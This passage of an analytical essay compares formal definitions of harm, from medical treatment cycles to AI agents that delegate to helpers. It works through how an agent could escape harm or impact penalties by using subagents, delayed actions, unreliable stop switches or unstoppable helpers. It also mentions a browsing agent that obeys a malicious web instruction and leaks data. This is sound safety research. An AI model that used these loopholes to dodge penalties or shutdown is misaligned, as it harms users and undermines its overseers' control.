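They define harm as the share of patients who do worse after a switch than they would have done without it. Switching from A to B harms patients who get outcome 2 but would have had outcome 4. Half of all patients get outcome 2 under B, and at most a sixth of all patients would have died under A, so the switch harms at least 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of all patients and at most 1/2. The other comparisons work the same way.

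| Switch | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| B to C | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| A to C | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. They could switch from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C back to A.

The circle arises even with complete data. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which they know every patient's outcome under each option, and healthier patients tend to do better whichever option they receive.

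| Share of patients | Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Outcome under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two thirds of these patients do better on B than on A, two thirds do better on C than on B, and two thirds do better on A than on C.

Giving harm extra weight can stop the circle. If doctors switch treatments only when more than twice as many patients would benefit as would be harmed, they reject both of the first two switches.

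### Does a fixed default remove the circle?

Using the same default for every comparison removes the circle, because each option then has only one harm figure. The shares of patients in the population above who do worse under each option than under the default are as follows.

| Default | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Each row ranks the options consistently, but the ranking changes with the default, from A-B-C to B-C-A to C-A-B. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides which option counts as least harmful.

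Sawant and Stensrud say the circle arises because their measure counts patients but ignores how much each one gains or loses. It gives the same weight to moving from A to B, which saves up to a sixth of patients from death, as to moving from B to C, which may only spare a sixth the side effects of a cure.

They cite Richens and colleagues among those who use this kind of definition, but Definition 3 does measure the size of each loss. An agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility can't cycle between treatments, even if each newly adopted treatment becomes the next default. It switches only if the expected benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the expected harm. By Theorem 1, every such switch raises expected utility, so no series of switches can lead back to the starting treatment. The penalty that Li and colleagues use counts patients, but for a single decision it also prevents cycles, because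 they subtract it from the average outcome.

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities differently. They treat the three comparisons as separate decisions about different pairs of outcomes, so preferring B to A, C to B and A to C isn't inconsistent. In their view, a doctor who has to pick one of the three options should score them all at once, using a utility function that depends on each patient's outcomes under all three. This always gives a consistent ranking, although the order of two options can depend on patients' outcomes under the third.

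The actual-cause account of Beckers and colleagues also avoids the circle, because it gives each option a single figure. The expected harm is 0.33 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.67 for C if the ranks 1 to 6 are used as utilities, only but-for causes count, and the default utility is 4, the value of staying as ill as before. If the default is a cure without side effects, the expected harm is 1 for all three.

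These results follow from how harm is measured when only but-for causes count. The harm in each context is the best utility the patient could have had minus the utility they got, with both capped at the default. The best possible utility is the same for every option, so minimizing expected harm means maximizing expected utility while ignoring gains above the default. A trial provides enough data to rank the options this way. The ranking also requires knowing the mechanism when the account counts harms that depend on holding facts fixed, such as the deaths of patients whom treatment 2 kills before the disease can.

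### Harm as lower expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud propose to drop counterfactuals. Under their interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful if it has lower expected utility than the standard treatment. Outcome rates from trials are enough to calculate this, and the resulting ranking of treatments can't be circular. But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities assigned to outcomes.

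| Utility of outcomes 1 to 6 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three rows respect the order of the outcomes, but the second and third rank the treatments in opposite ways. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any ranking, and they leave that choice to existing research on measuring people's preferences. This isn't a special weakness of their proposal, because a doctor using Definition 3 needs utilities too. Definition 3 also requires a default and joint counterfactuals, two disputed inputs that their proposal avoids.

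The drawback of the interventionist definition of harm is that gains to some patients can cancel out losses to others. If treatment 1 is the standard, switching to treatment 2 does no interventionist harm, because both have an 80% survival rate. Yet 16% of patients die after treatment 2 but would have lived with treatment 1. By Theorem 4, no fixed adjustment to the utilities prevents this in every environment.

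The interventionist definition also applies only to averages over a group. It can guide a doctor choosing a treatment, but a court deciding whether the treatment harmed a particular patient would still need a counterfactual or causal definition.

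## Whether harm done by a helper counts: a single choice

In the medical cases, the treatment acts on the patient directly. An AI agent often delegates work to a helper, which can be a subagent, a copy of itself, another model or a person. If its objective penalizes only the harm it does itself, it can avoid the penalty by leaving the harmful step to a helper.

Researchers have met this problem with impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing its surroundings too much or gaining too much power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains with examples how subagents can undermine such penalties. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, traces the failure to penalties that refer to the agent itself. A penalty on increases in the agent's own abilities doesn't cover a subagent's abilities, so the agent can stay weak and build a strong subagent. A penalty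 based only on the state of the world also covers changes made by a subagent, because it applies no matter who made them.

Both definitions of harm start from the affected person's well-being, which is part of the state of the world. That is promising, but both also require choosing a comparison, and some choices again fail to count harm done by a helper.

Nobody appears to have asked directly whether harm done by a helper counts under either definition. Richens and colleagues consider a single agent performing a single action, though they think their definitions could be extended to several agents. Beckers and colleagues also judge one act at a time. The verdicts below therefore come from applying the two definitions to a case that neither group worked out.

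### One agent, one helper, one person

Carol has some savings, and an agent decides whether to deploy a helper to manage them. Let D be 1 if the agent deploys the helper, and H be 1 if the helper loses the savings. Carol's utility U is 1 if she keeps them and 0 if she doesn't. In the plainest version there are two equations:

- H = D, so the helper loses the savings whenever the agent deploys it;
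- U = 1 − H.

The agent deploys the helper, and Carol ends up with a utility of 0. If the default action is not to deploy, she would have kept her savings and had a utility of 1, so the total harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

For the actual-cause account, let the default utility be 1. Carol's utility is below the default, so H1 holds. Deploying the helper is a but-for cause of her loss, and she would have been better off without it, so H2 and H3 hold too. The agent therefore strictly harmed her, and the amount of harm is again 1.

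The helper's own act also has a harm of 1, compared with leaving the savings alone. The two figures aren't shares of Carol's loss, and the helper's involvement doesn't reduce the agent's figure. People find responsibility harder to assign. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when AI agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads over owners, users and designers in ways that make it hard to attribute cleanly.

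Total harm also doesn't require recognizing H as a helper. H could be a spreadsheet or a falling rock, as long as the model correctly predicts what happens to Carol. This is an advantage because identifying subagents in general is, according to Stuart Armstrong's comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a very tricky unsolved problem that he suspects has no solution.

### A helper that chooses for itself

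Now suppose the helper makes its own decisions and loses the savings with probability *q*. In the model, its choice is another background factor, so the helper would lose the savings in a share *q* of contexts if deployed. The expected harm of deploying it is *q* on both accounts. If the loss happens, the harm is 1, however small *q* was.

Harm is easier to estimate here than for the two treatments because Carol is certain to keep her savings if the agent does nothing. Anyone who loses money with the helper would therefore have kept it without the helper. The expected harm is the helper's failure rate, which ordinary testing can estimate without a causal model.

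A harm-averse agent can still use an imperfect helper. If a helper that behaves well improves Carol's utility by *b*, the agent deploys it when

(1 − q) × b > (1 + λ) × q

With *q* = 0.01 and λ = 100, the value Richens and colleagues used for a drug, *b* has to exceed 1.02. If a helper fails once in a hundred times, each success would have to be worth slightly more to Carol than everything she stood to lose.

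Under some legal doctrines, another person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between an earlier act and an injury. On this view, someone who lends a friend a car doesn't cause an attack that the friend then decides to commit with it. Neither formal definition has such a rule, so lending the car has a harm of 1 if the default is not to lend it and the victim would have been safe without the loan.

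Despite this doctrine, courts may hold people liable for later acts they should have foreseen, and employers commonly answer for what their employees do at work. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways of attributing responsibility. One requires a free and voluntary choice made with actual knowledge of the facts. The other, based on negligence, requires that a person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The formal definitions include only the causation requirement. Foresight affects the agent's decision through *q*, but not whether the agent caused harm.

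The definitions also don't single out a main culprit. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a browsing agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The operator's account remains responsible for the session, but the paper calls the attacker the proximate cause. In a causal model where the leak requires both the deployment and the attack, each is a but-for cause, and the definitions attribute the same harm to each.

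*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "downstream principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. A language model is responsible for accepting an agent's request, and the agent is responsible for accepting the model's recommendation. Alone, this principle would shift responsibility for a bad instruction towards the helper that followed it. But the paper also makes the agent ultimately responsible for protecting the end user from harm and for fixing any problems that involve third parties.

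Self-driving cars offer a precedent closer to the formal verdict. Beckers and colleagues report that the law commissions in Britain recommended making manufacturers, not drivers, legally responsible for crashes. A manufacturer would then be responsible even when the car's own decisions led to the crash.

### When somebody else would have deployed one

Suppose a rival would have deployed an equally bad helper if the agent hadn't. Let R be 1 if the rival's helper loses the savings. The equations are now:

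- H = D;
- R = 1 − D;
- U = 0 if H or R is 1, and otherwise U = 1.

The agent deploys its helper and Carol loses her savings. She would have lost them anyway, so the total harm is 0. On the actual-cause account, we can hold fixed that the rival's helper did nothing. Carol then keeps her savings if the agent doesn't deploy its helper, so the harm is 1. It is also strict harm, because H3 allows ties. The case has the same structure as Batman's heart attack, with the rival in the role of the cannonball.

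The total harm is zero only if the rival's helper would have failed the same people. Suppose each helper fails 10% of its customers, independently of the other. Of the people whom the agent's helper fails, nine in ten would have been safe with the rival's, so the expected total harm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, almost as high as with no rival. The expected benefit is also 0.09, from people whom only the rival's helper would have failed. An agent that uses a rival as an excuse therefore needs to know how much the two helpers' failures overlap, as well as how often the rival's helper fails. Two copies of the same model might well fail in the same cases, which would make the excuse stronger.

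In practice, people seem to want the rival to affect the judgment but not decide it alone. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's model Claude that lists factors to weigh. One is the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions, which is low if a request involves freely available information. Others are the probability and severity of the harm, and how far Claude is responsible for it.

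More oddly, the actual-cause account also assigns a harm of 1 to holding back. If the agent holds back, the rival's helper loses Carol's savings. If the agent had instead deployed its own helper, with that helper's inaction held fixed, the rival would have stayed out and Carol would have kept her money. Holding back is therefore an actual cause of her loss.

The equations are the same as in the case of the officer, the loyal soldier and the spy, where the victim was shot whether or not the officer gave the order. An agent that minimized harm on this account would have no reason to prefer holding back. Minimizing total harm would give it no reason either, because total harm is 0 for both options.

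### When deploying is the default

Definition 3 gives any default action a harm of 0, so deploying the helper has a harm of 0 if it is the default. The actual-cause account still gives a harm of 1, as long as Carol's default utility remains 1.

Deploying a helper could easily become the default, since delegation is already common in software work. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) recommends using subagents to keep clutter out of the coordinating agent's working memory, and says that agent should have explicit rules for when and how to delegate. If a designer used such rules as the default policy, every delegation that followed them would carry no harm penalty.

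A more specific default would help. Suppose the default is to deploy a tightly restricted helper that fails 1% of the time, and the agent instead deploys one with wider permissions that fails 3% of the time. The expected harm of the agent's choice is then between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on whether the two helpers would fail the same people. This counts the extra danger against the agent, but not the 1% built into the default.

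### Ignoring what other agents do

The hardest problem comes from Richens and colleagues' suggestion to measure how harmful an act is in itself by excluding causal paths that run through other agents' actions. When Alice robs Bob before Eve can, this rule gives a harm of 1 instead of 0.

In Carol's case, we hold the helper's behaviour fixed at what it actually did, which was to lose her savings. She then loses them even if the agent doesn't deploy the helper, so the same rule that counts the thief's act as harmful gives the deployment a harm of 0.

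The two cases differ because Alice's act stopped another agent from doing harm, whereas the deployment led another agent to do it. Holding the other agent's behaviour fixed removes Alice's excuse, but in Carol's case it removes the only way the agent harmed her.

How much this matters depends on the agent's objective. An agent that maximizes Carol's harm-penalized utility still wouldn't deploy a bad helper without an offsetting benefit, because the helper lowers her expected utility. But Richens and colleagues allow for agents with other aims. Suppose an agent earns a fee for each deployment and maximizes the fee minus λ times the harm. If it counts total harm, it deploys the helper only when the fee exceeds λ × *q*, but if it counts only direct harm, it deploys the helper for any fee.

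Richens and colleagues come closest to addressing helpers when they suggest, as a compromise, a lower aversion to harm that comes through other agents' actions. This is better than ignoring such harm, but it still rewards delegation. Suppose an agent can do a job itself with a 5% chance of causing a harm of 1, or give it to a helper with a 10% chance of causing the same harm. Let the harm aversion λ be 9 for direct harm and 1 for harm through a helper. The lost utility and the harm penalty together lower the agent's expected score by 0.05 × (1 + 9) = 0.5 if it does the job itself, and by 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 if it delegates. The agent therefore delegates, which doubles the expected harm.

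Other ways of separating the paths don't clearly do better. *Path-specific harm decomposition* defines direct harm by holding the intermediate variable at the value it would have had without the treatment, not at its actual value. With deployment as the treatment, the direct harm to Carol is 0 and the indirect harm is 1, so an agent that penalized both would count the harm to her. But in the robbery example, Eve would have robbed Bob without Alice, and the method holds that fixed. Bob loses his clubs in every comparison, so the direct, indirect and total harm are all 0.

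*Who is Responsible?* (2024) also holds other agents' actions fixed, to divide responsibility for safety failures among machines such as vehicles. In its counterfactual, one vehicle acts differently at a given moment while the others do what they actually did at that moment. From the next moment on, every vehicle acts as safely as possible. In Carol's case, a helper that acted safely after its deployment wouldn't lose her savings, so deploying it would make no difference.

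One repair is to exclude a path through another agent only when the act prevented that agent from doing harm, and to include it when the act led to the harm. This gives a harm of 1 for the robbery and for the deployment, with or without a rival. But it also gives 1 for the officer who stays ashore while his soldier drowns, even though a rescue could never have saved the soldier. Staying ashore prevented sharpshooter 1 from firing, so we hold his not firing fixed, and it led sharpshooter 2 to fire, so we let that change. In the resulting counterfactual, neither sharpshooter fires and the rescue succeeds.

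### Another agent, or part of the act?

The alternative is to treat the helper as part of the agent's own act and exclude only paths through agents that aren't helpers. The enemy sharpshooters aren't the officer's helpers, so both stay fixed, and he does no harm.

| Case | Total harm | All other agents excluded | Only non-helpers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | 0 | 1 | 1 |
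| Agent deploys a harmful helper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent deploys it, but a rival would have | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Officer stays ashore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice shoots Bob to spare him torture | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column probably matches most people's judgment in every case except the mercy shot, for which Richens and colleagues use total harm.

Treating the helper as part of the act also improves the actual-cause account. If we remove the variable H, deployment leads directly to Carol's loss. When the agent deploys, we can still hold fixed that the rival did nothing, and the harm is still 1. But when the agent holds back and the rival deploys, we can no longer hold fixed that the helper did nothing. Carol loses her savings under every comparison, so holding back does no harm. The agent then has a reason to hold back, which it lacked when the helper had its own variable.

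We can't tell from the equations who is a helper. The second sharpshooter fires because the officer stayed ashore, and the helper acts because the agent deployed it. Each does harm exactly when the first agent makes a particular choice, so we need facts from outside the model to tell them apart.

One possible test is whether the agent controls the helper. *Low impact agency* says that if an agent still controls a subagent when the subagent begins to act, the subagent's actions are part of the agent's own. This is sensible for a tool that waits for each command, but as a general test it could let an agent avoid responsibility for harm by giving up control. A helper that nobody can stop would count as an independent agent, although it may be the most dangerous kind to deploy.

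A test based on whether the agent created the helper is harder to evade. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the word "replicant" for any AI agent that another AI agent has created, whether it is a temporary subagent or a lasting copy with its own work. But an agent can also delegate a task to an AI that already exists, which makes that AI a subagent but not a replicant. The test would miss that AI, as well as any person the agent hired.

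A test based on authority covers more cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* groups an agent with all the AI agents that act under authority derived from it, and when an agent delegates to an existing AI, the test is whether the delegation was authorized. Authority is hard to prove, since an AI agent can currently create others without registering them or recording the authority under which they act. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorization priorities in February 2026, so better records may follow. A helper that exceeds its instructions would still be a hard case, because if it no longer counted as part of the act, the agent would have a reason to give narrow instructions that it expected the helper to ignore.

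Richens and colleagues use total harm for the mercy shot because Alice fired in order to change what Eve would do. An agent deploys a helper in order to have it act, so by the same reasoning the path through the helper should count. Richens and colleagues also observe that people usually exclude a path because they don't see its results as natural consequences of the act. Losses that a helper causes while doing its assigned job seem to be a natural consequence of giving it the job.

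I think the safest rule for a designer is to count whatever the agent created, deployed or instructed as part of its act, even if the agent can no longer control it. This would make the agent somewhat overcautious. The rule would be too broad if it also covered everyone who merely learned something from the agent, since a chemistry tutor would then be responsible for anything its students made. The line between instructing someone and informing them is blurred, but designers already have to draw it. The guidance for Claude covers both its own actions and help it gives to people who intend harm, and includes Claude's degree of responsibility as a factor.

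### Failing to stop a helper that is already running

Suppose the helper is already running and will lose Carol's savings unless the agent stops it. The agent does nothing. The harm is 0 if the default is to do nothing, but the total harm is 1 if the default is to stop helpers that are about to cause damage.

The actual-cause account gives a harm of 1 in either case, because not stopping the helper is a but-for cause of the loss. Beckers and colleagues accept that failing to act can be a cause, for example when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. But the promise plays no part in the causal condition. So if Carol's default utility is 1, any passing agent that could have stopped the helper harmed her as much as the agent that deployed it. Default actions can distinguish the two agents if the deploying agent's default is to stop the helper and the passing agent's default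 is to leave it alone. Richens and colleagues use default actions to distinguish a doctor from a bystander in the same way.

If the stop command works only with probability *s*, the expected harm of doing nothing is *s*, because Carol would have lost her savings anyway where the command would have failed. So the harder a helper is to stop, the less harm an agent does by failing to stop it. An agent that built a helper without a stop command would do no harm at this stage. The designer has to make sure the penalty applies to the decision to build it that way.

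An agent doesn't automatically count harm done by a helper, as an example in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows. An agent that runs a car factory can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops production when the main agent sends a signal, and the other kind keeps building petrol cars whatever happens. One version of the main agent, designed to accept being stopped itself, is indifferent to whether it builds the unstoppable kind. The designer has to correct the main agent's objective again before it avoids building that kind.

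### People the model leaves out, and helpers the agent misjudges

Both definitions count harm only to people whose utility is in the model. Suppose the helper raises Carol's utility by 0.5, partly by taking money from Dave, who loses 0.3. If the model contains only Carol's utility, deploying the helper counts as a benefit of 0.5 and no harm. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* allows a separate utility and default for each person, but someone still has to include Dave in the model. Deciding whom to include is harder with helpers, because they may affect people the agent never considered.

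The agent has to calculate harm for each person before adding it up. If it added Dave's utility to Carol's first, the total would rise by 0.2 and Definition 3 would still give no harm. Calculating for each person gives a harm of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5. With λ = 10, the score is 0.5 − 11 × 0.3 = −2.8, so the agent doesn't deploy the helper.

An agent can also be wrong about its helper. Bellot and colleagues define one kind of expected harm as the probability, according to an AI's internal model, that its decision would have a bad result for someone who did well under a baseline decision. For Carol, this is the agent's estimate of *q*. Suppose the agent estimates *q* at 0.01 when it is actually 0.3, a well-behaved helper is worth 0.5 to Carol, and λ is 10. The agent calculates a benefit of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 and a weighted harm of 11 × 0.01 = 0.11, so it deploys the helper. With the true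 value of *q*, it would calculate a benefit of 0.35 and a weighted harm of 3.3, and refuse.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents remain vulnerable to wrong models. However, an agent gains nothing by staying ignorant about the helper. If testing the helper doesn't itself lower the agent's score, then by the agent's own estimate the results can't lower its expected score either, because it is free to ignore them.

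If the helper then loses Carol's savings, the harm is 1 whatever the agent believed. Beckers and colleagues keep harm separate from blame, and an honest mistake affects blame. Under the guidance for Claude, being deceived into causing harm is likewise a reason to consider Claude less responsible. An agent's objective can't allow for honest mistakes by itself, because the agent has only its own estimate of *q* when it chooses.

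### The verdicts side by side

Unless otherwise noted in a row, the default action is not to deploy the helper, the default utility is 1, and the helper has its own variable under the actual-cause account. Excluding paths through any other agent, including the helper, would give 0 in every row.

| Case | Total harm | Only non-helpers excluded | Actual-cause account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deploys a helper that loses Carol's savings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
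| Helper loses them with probability *q* | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| Agent deploys, but a rival's helper would have failed Carol too | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent holds back and the rival deploys | 0 | 0 | 1, or 0 if the helper is part of the act |
| Deploying is the default action | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent doesn't stop its running helper, and the default is to do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent doesn't stop its running helper, and the default is to stop it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
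| Helper harms only someone the model leaves out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent believes *q* is 0.01 when it is 0.3 | 0.01 by its own estimate, 0.3 in fact | 0.01 by its own estimate, 0.3 in fact | 0.01 by its own estimate, 0.3 in fact |

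## Helpers that act later, and harm spread over many agents

When an agent makes a single choice, total harm includes the damage its helper does, provided that deploying the helper isn't the default. But most agents make many choices in a row, and then the penalty can disappear even though the helper does the same damage. The penalty can also disappear when several agents each do enough to cause the harm on their own.

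### A harm penalty at every step

Reinforcement learning agents usually rely on a Bellman equation, which scores an action by its immediate reward plus the score of what the agent does next. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues give a harm-averse version:

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λ × h(a, s, s′) + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(a′, s′)]

*s* is the current state, *s′* is the next state and π is the agent's policy. *R* is the reward, which serves as the affected person's utility at that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The harm *h* is Definition 3 applied to a single step, with a default action that depends on the current state.

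Richens and colleagues are thinking of medicine, where standard rules often specify a treatment for a patient in a given condition. The equation is convenient because the penalty at each step depends only on that step, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use *R* − λ*h* as its reward.

The problem comes from comparing, at each step, with what the default would have led to from the current state. Suppose λ is 1 and there is no discounting. The agent can take a gamble on someone's behalf that gives a reward of +12 or −10 with equal probability, or do nothing, which is the default and gives a reward of 0. The gamble has an expected reward of 1 and an expected harm of ½ × 10 = 5, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4 and the agent refuses it.

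Now let the agent build a helper that will take the same gamble at the next step, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

| | First step | Second step | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble directly | 1 − 5 | 0 | −4 |
| Build the helper, then do nothing | 0 | 1 − 0 | +1 |

Building the helper yields 0 at the first step, the same as doing nothing, so it does no harm there. At the second step the helper gambles while the agent does nothing, which is the default and so never does harm. The agent therefore builds the helper, even though the person faces the same even chance of losing 10 that made the direct gamble unacceptable.

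If the agent could cancel the gamble at the second step, the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Cancelling yields 0, whereas the default of letting the helper carry on would have yielded 12 half the time. The expected harm of cancelling is therefore 6, and cancelling scores −6.

A timed order to place the bet would work as well as an intelligent helper, because the equation doesn't count any harm that occurs after the step that caused it.

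### Two ways to restore the penalty

One remedy is to treat everything the agent does as one long action and compare the person's total reward with the total under a default policy followed from the start. If the agent had never done anything, there would have been no helper and the total would have been 0. Under this comparison, building the helper has an expected harm of 5 and scores −4, the same as gambling directly.

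The other remedy keeps the step-by-step equation but changes the default. Suppose the default is to switch off any running helper. Under this default, letting the helper gamble causes an expected harm of 5 and scores 1 − 5 = −4. Switching the helper off scores 0, so the agent gains nothing by building it.

An unreliable switch reopens the loophole, because pressing it is the default and carries no penalty even when it fails. With a switch that works nine times in ten, the agent would build the helper, try to switch it off, and expect to gain 0.1. A less reliable switch would increase the expected gain. As with a single choice, the penalty would have to apply to building such a helper, which the step-by-step equation doesn't allow.

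### The same problem in side-effect penalties

Researchers met this problem earlier while trying to stop agents from causing unnecessary side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and they compare three baselines.

| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Counterpart for harm |
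|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent was deployed | how well off the person was before |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had done nothing since then | whole histories |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | the harm-averse Bellman equation |

Using the starting state as the baseline makes agents interfere with changes they didn't cause. In one test environment, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change.

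The inaction baseline avoids this but can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. For example, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation.

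The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because each change counts only once. But in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The harm-averse Bellman equation misses the helper's gamble in the same way.

To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues add *inaction rollouts*, which predict what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. They compare the rollout that follows the agent's latest action with the rollout that follows doing nothing instead. For the gamble, they compare "build the helper, then do nothing" with "do nothing, then do nothing". The expected harm of 5 now appears at the first step, so the score for building the helper is −4 again.

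In small grid-world experiments, two of their penalties, when combined with stepwise inaction, avoided all the bad incentives they tested for. One measures how many states the agent can no longer reach, and the other measures how its ability to pursue various goals has changed. They didn't claim to have solved the problem of side effects, and subagents soon turned out to pose a further difficulty.

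### Armstrong's argument about subagents

Stuart Armstrong points out that a stepwise penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so an agent can build a subagent and then do nothing forever. In his example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the subagent stays still for two turns and then acts freely. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a certain button. The subagent's short wait leaves that ability unchanged, so the agent incurs no penalty while building the subagent or afterwards.

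*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* extends the argument to penalties that don't refer to the agent, such as a penalty on changes in a very large number of facts about the world. These penalties still cover subagents under a whole-episode inaction baseline, but not under plain stepwise inaction. The same applies to harm, so the comparison must start from before the helper existed.

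Krakovna replied in the comments that rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects, and a designer can choose what to measure so that creating a subagent triggers a penalty. Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into a whole-episode one from the moment the subagent exists. He added that the penalty for creating a subagent might still be smaller than the penalty for doing anything else useful.

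His second point also applies to harm. Suppose the first stage of a job leaves someone 10 worse off and the second leaves them 20 better off. An agent that does the job itself is penalized for the harm in the first stage, because the rollout assumes that it will then stop. With λ = 1, the whole job scores 10 − 10 = 0. If the agent instead builds a helper that will carry out both stages, the rollout leaves the person 10 better off, so building the helper counts as harmless and scores 10. The agent therefore prefers to delegate, even though the person gets the same result either way.

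Rollouts also fail if they assume a different policy from the step-by-step comparison. Armstrong describes a subagent that behaves well while the agent follows the policy assumed in the rollout, and otherwise does what it likes. Suppose the rollout assumes that the agent will supervise its helper, while the default at each step is to do nothing. A helper that gambles only when unsupervised looks harmless when the agent builds it. The agent then follows the default by leaving it alone, and again scores +1. Using the same default policy for the rollout and the step-by-step comparison prevents this.

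Armstrong thinks the problem goes beyond subagents. Some penalties depend on what the agent could do, and an agent can reduce those by limiting its own options. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a robot's goal is to reach a blue button, but it is penalized for getting closer to a red one. If it first disables its ability to move south, which it doesn't need, it can walk past the red button without a penalty because it can no longer reach that button quickly. The same trick works with the starting-state and whole-episode baselines. A penalty on harm to people is safer in this respect, since giving up an option the agent would never use doesn't change what happens to anyone.

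### The price of comparing whole histories

Comparing whole histories handles the delayed helper well, but it lets an agent offset later harm with earlier help. Once the agent has rescued the vase, it can break it without any harm being counted, because the owner is no worse off than if the agent had never arrived. The harm penalty doesn't encourage this, because it ignores improvements, but it doesn't discourage it either. The consequences are worse with people. If an agent saves a patient who would otherwise have died, nothing it later does to that patient counts as harm unless it leaves them worse off than if they had died. The step-by-step equation would count a later injury in full.

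The agent's attitude to risk also depends on the past. With λ = 1, it refuses a gamble of +12 or −10 for someone who has neither gained nor lost through its actions. If it has already lost the person 10, the gamble leads to a total of +2 or −20. This scores −9 − 10 = −19, whereas stopping scores −10 − 10 = −20, so the agent gambles to win the money back. It also gambles if it has already gained the person 12, because even a loss would leave them ahead. From the start, it accepts a fixed series of ten such gambles but refuses a series of nine.

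A whole-history comparison also requires the agent to predict what would have happened if it had followed the default policy ever since deployment. That may be feasible for a five-minute task, but if an agent has run a company's purchasing for three years, the imagined history has different suppliers and perhaps different staff, and any estimate of someone's well-being in it would be little more than a guess. The agent also has to keep track of the imagined history as it learns, because the penalty depends on more than the current state.

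Step-by-step comparison has its own problem when the default is to do nothing. Halfway through an operation, doing nothing means leaving the patient open, so almost any way of finishing counts as harmless. Making the default to finish competently would solve this, just as making the default to switch helpers off solves part of the helper problem. But someone has to specify such a default for every kind of state the agent might bring about.

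A reasonable compromise is to set the harm penalty for each action when the agent takes it, based on all the action's foreseeable later effects, and to use one default policy throughout. This penalises the delayed gamble without letting earlier good deeds offset later injuries. It still favours delegating jobs that get worse before they get better, which seems a tolerable fault.

### Two helpers, either of which is enough

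In the cases so far, the outcome depended on one agent's choice. Suppose instead that two agents each deploy a helper, and either helper alone would lose all of Carol's savings. Both helpers act, and her utility falls from 1 to 0.

If the first agent hadn't deployed its helper, the second agent's helper would have lost the savings anyway, so the first agent's total harm is 0. The same reasoning applies to the second agent.

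The actual-cause account of Beckers and colleagues doesn't help either. It handled the case of the rival who would have stepped in because the rival's helper had not in fact acted, and we could hold that fixed. Here the other helper did act, and holding facts at their actual values can't remove that action, so neither deployment alone is a cause of the loss. The two deployments together are a cause, because Carol keeps her savings if we change both. Their joint harm is therefore 1, although each has a harm of 0.

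The verdict changes if one helper acted first. Suppose the first helper emptied the account and the second found nothing to take. If the model records this, we can hold fixed that the second helper took nothing, and the first helper alone then did a harm of 1. So the result can depend on a difference of a fraction of a second in a server log, and on whether the modeller chose to include it.

Assigning zero harm to each agent when both deploy their helpers creates a bad incentive. Suppose each agent earns a fee for deploying and maximizes the fee minus λ times its own total harm. If an agent thinks the other will deploy with probability *p*, its expected harm from deploying is 1 − *p*. With λ = 100 and a fee of 1, it deploys if *p* exceeds 0.99. So if each agent is more than 99% sure that the other will deploy, both deploy and neither is penalized.

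A single agent can produce the same effect by deploying both helpers in turn. Deploying the first makes no difference if the agent will deploy the second anyway, and deploying the second makes no difference once the first is running.

### Judging the acts together

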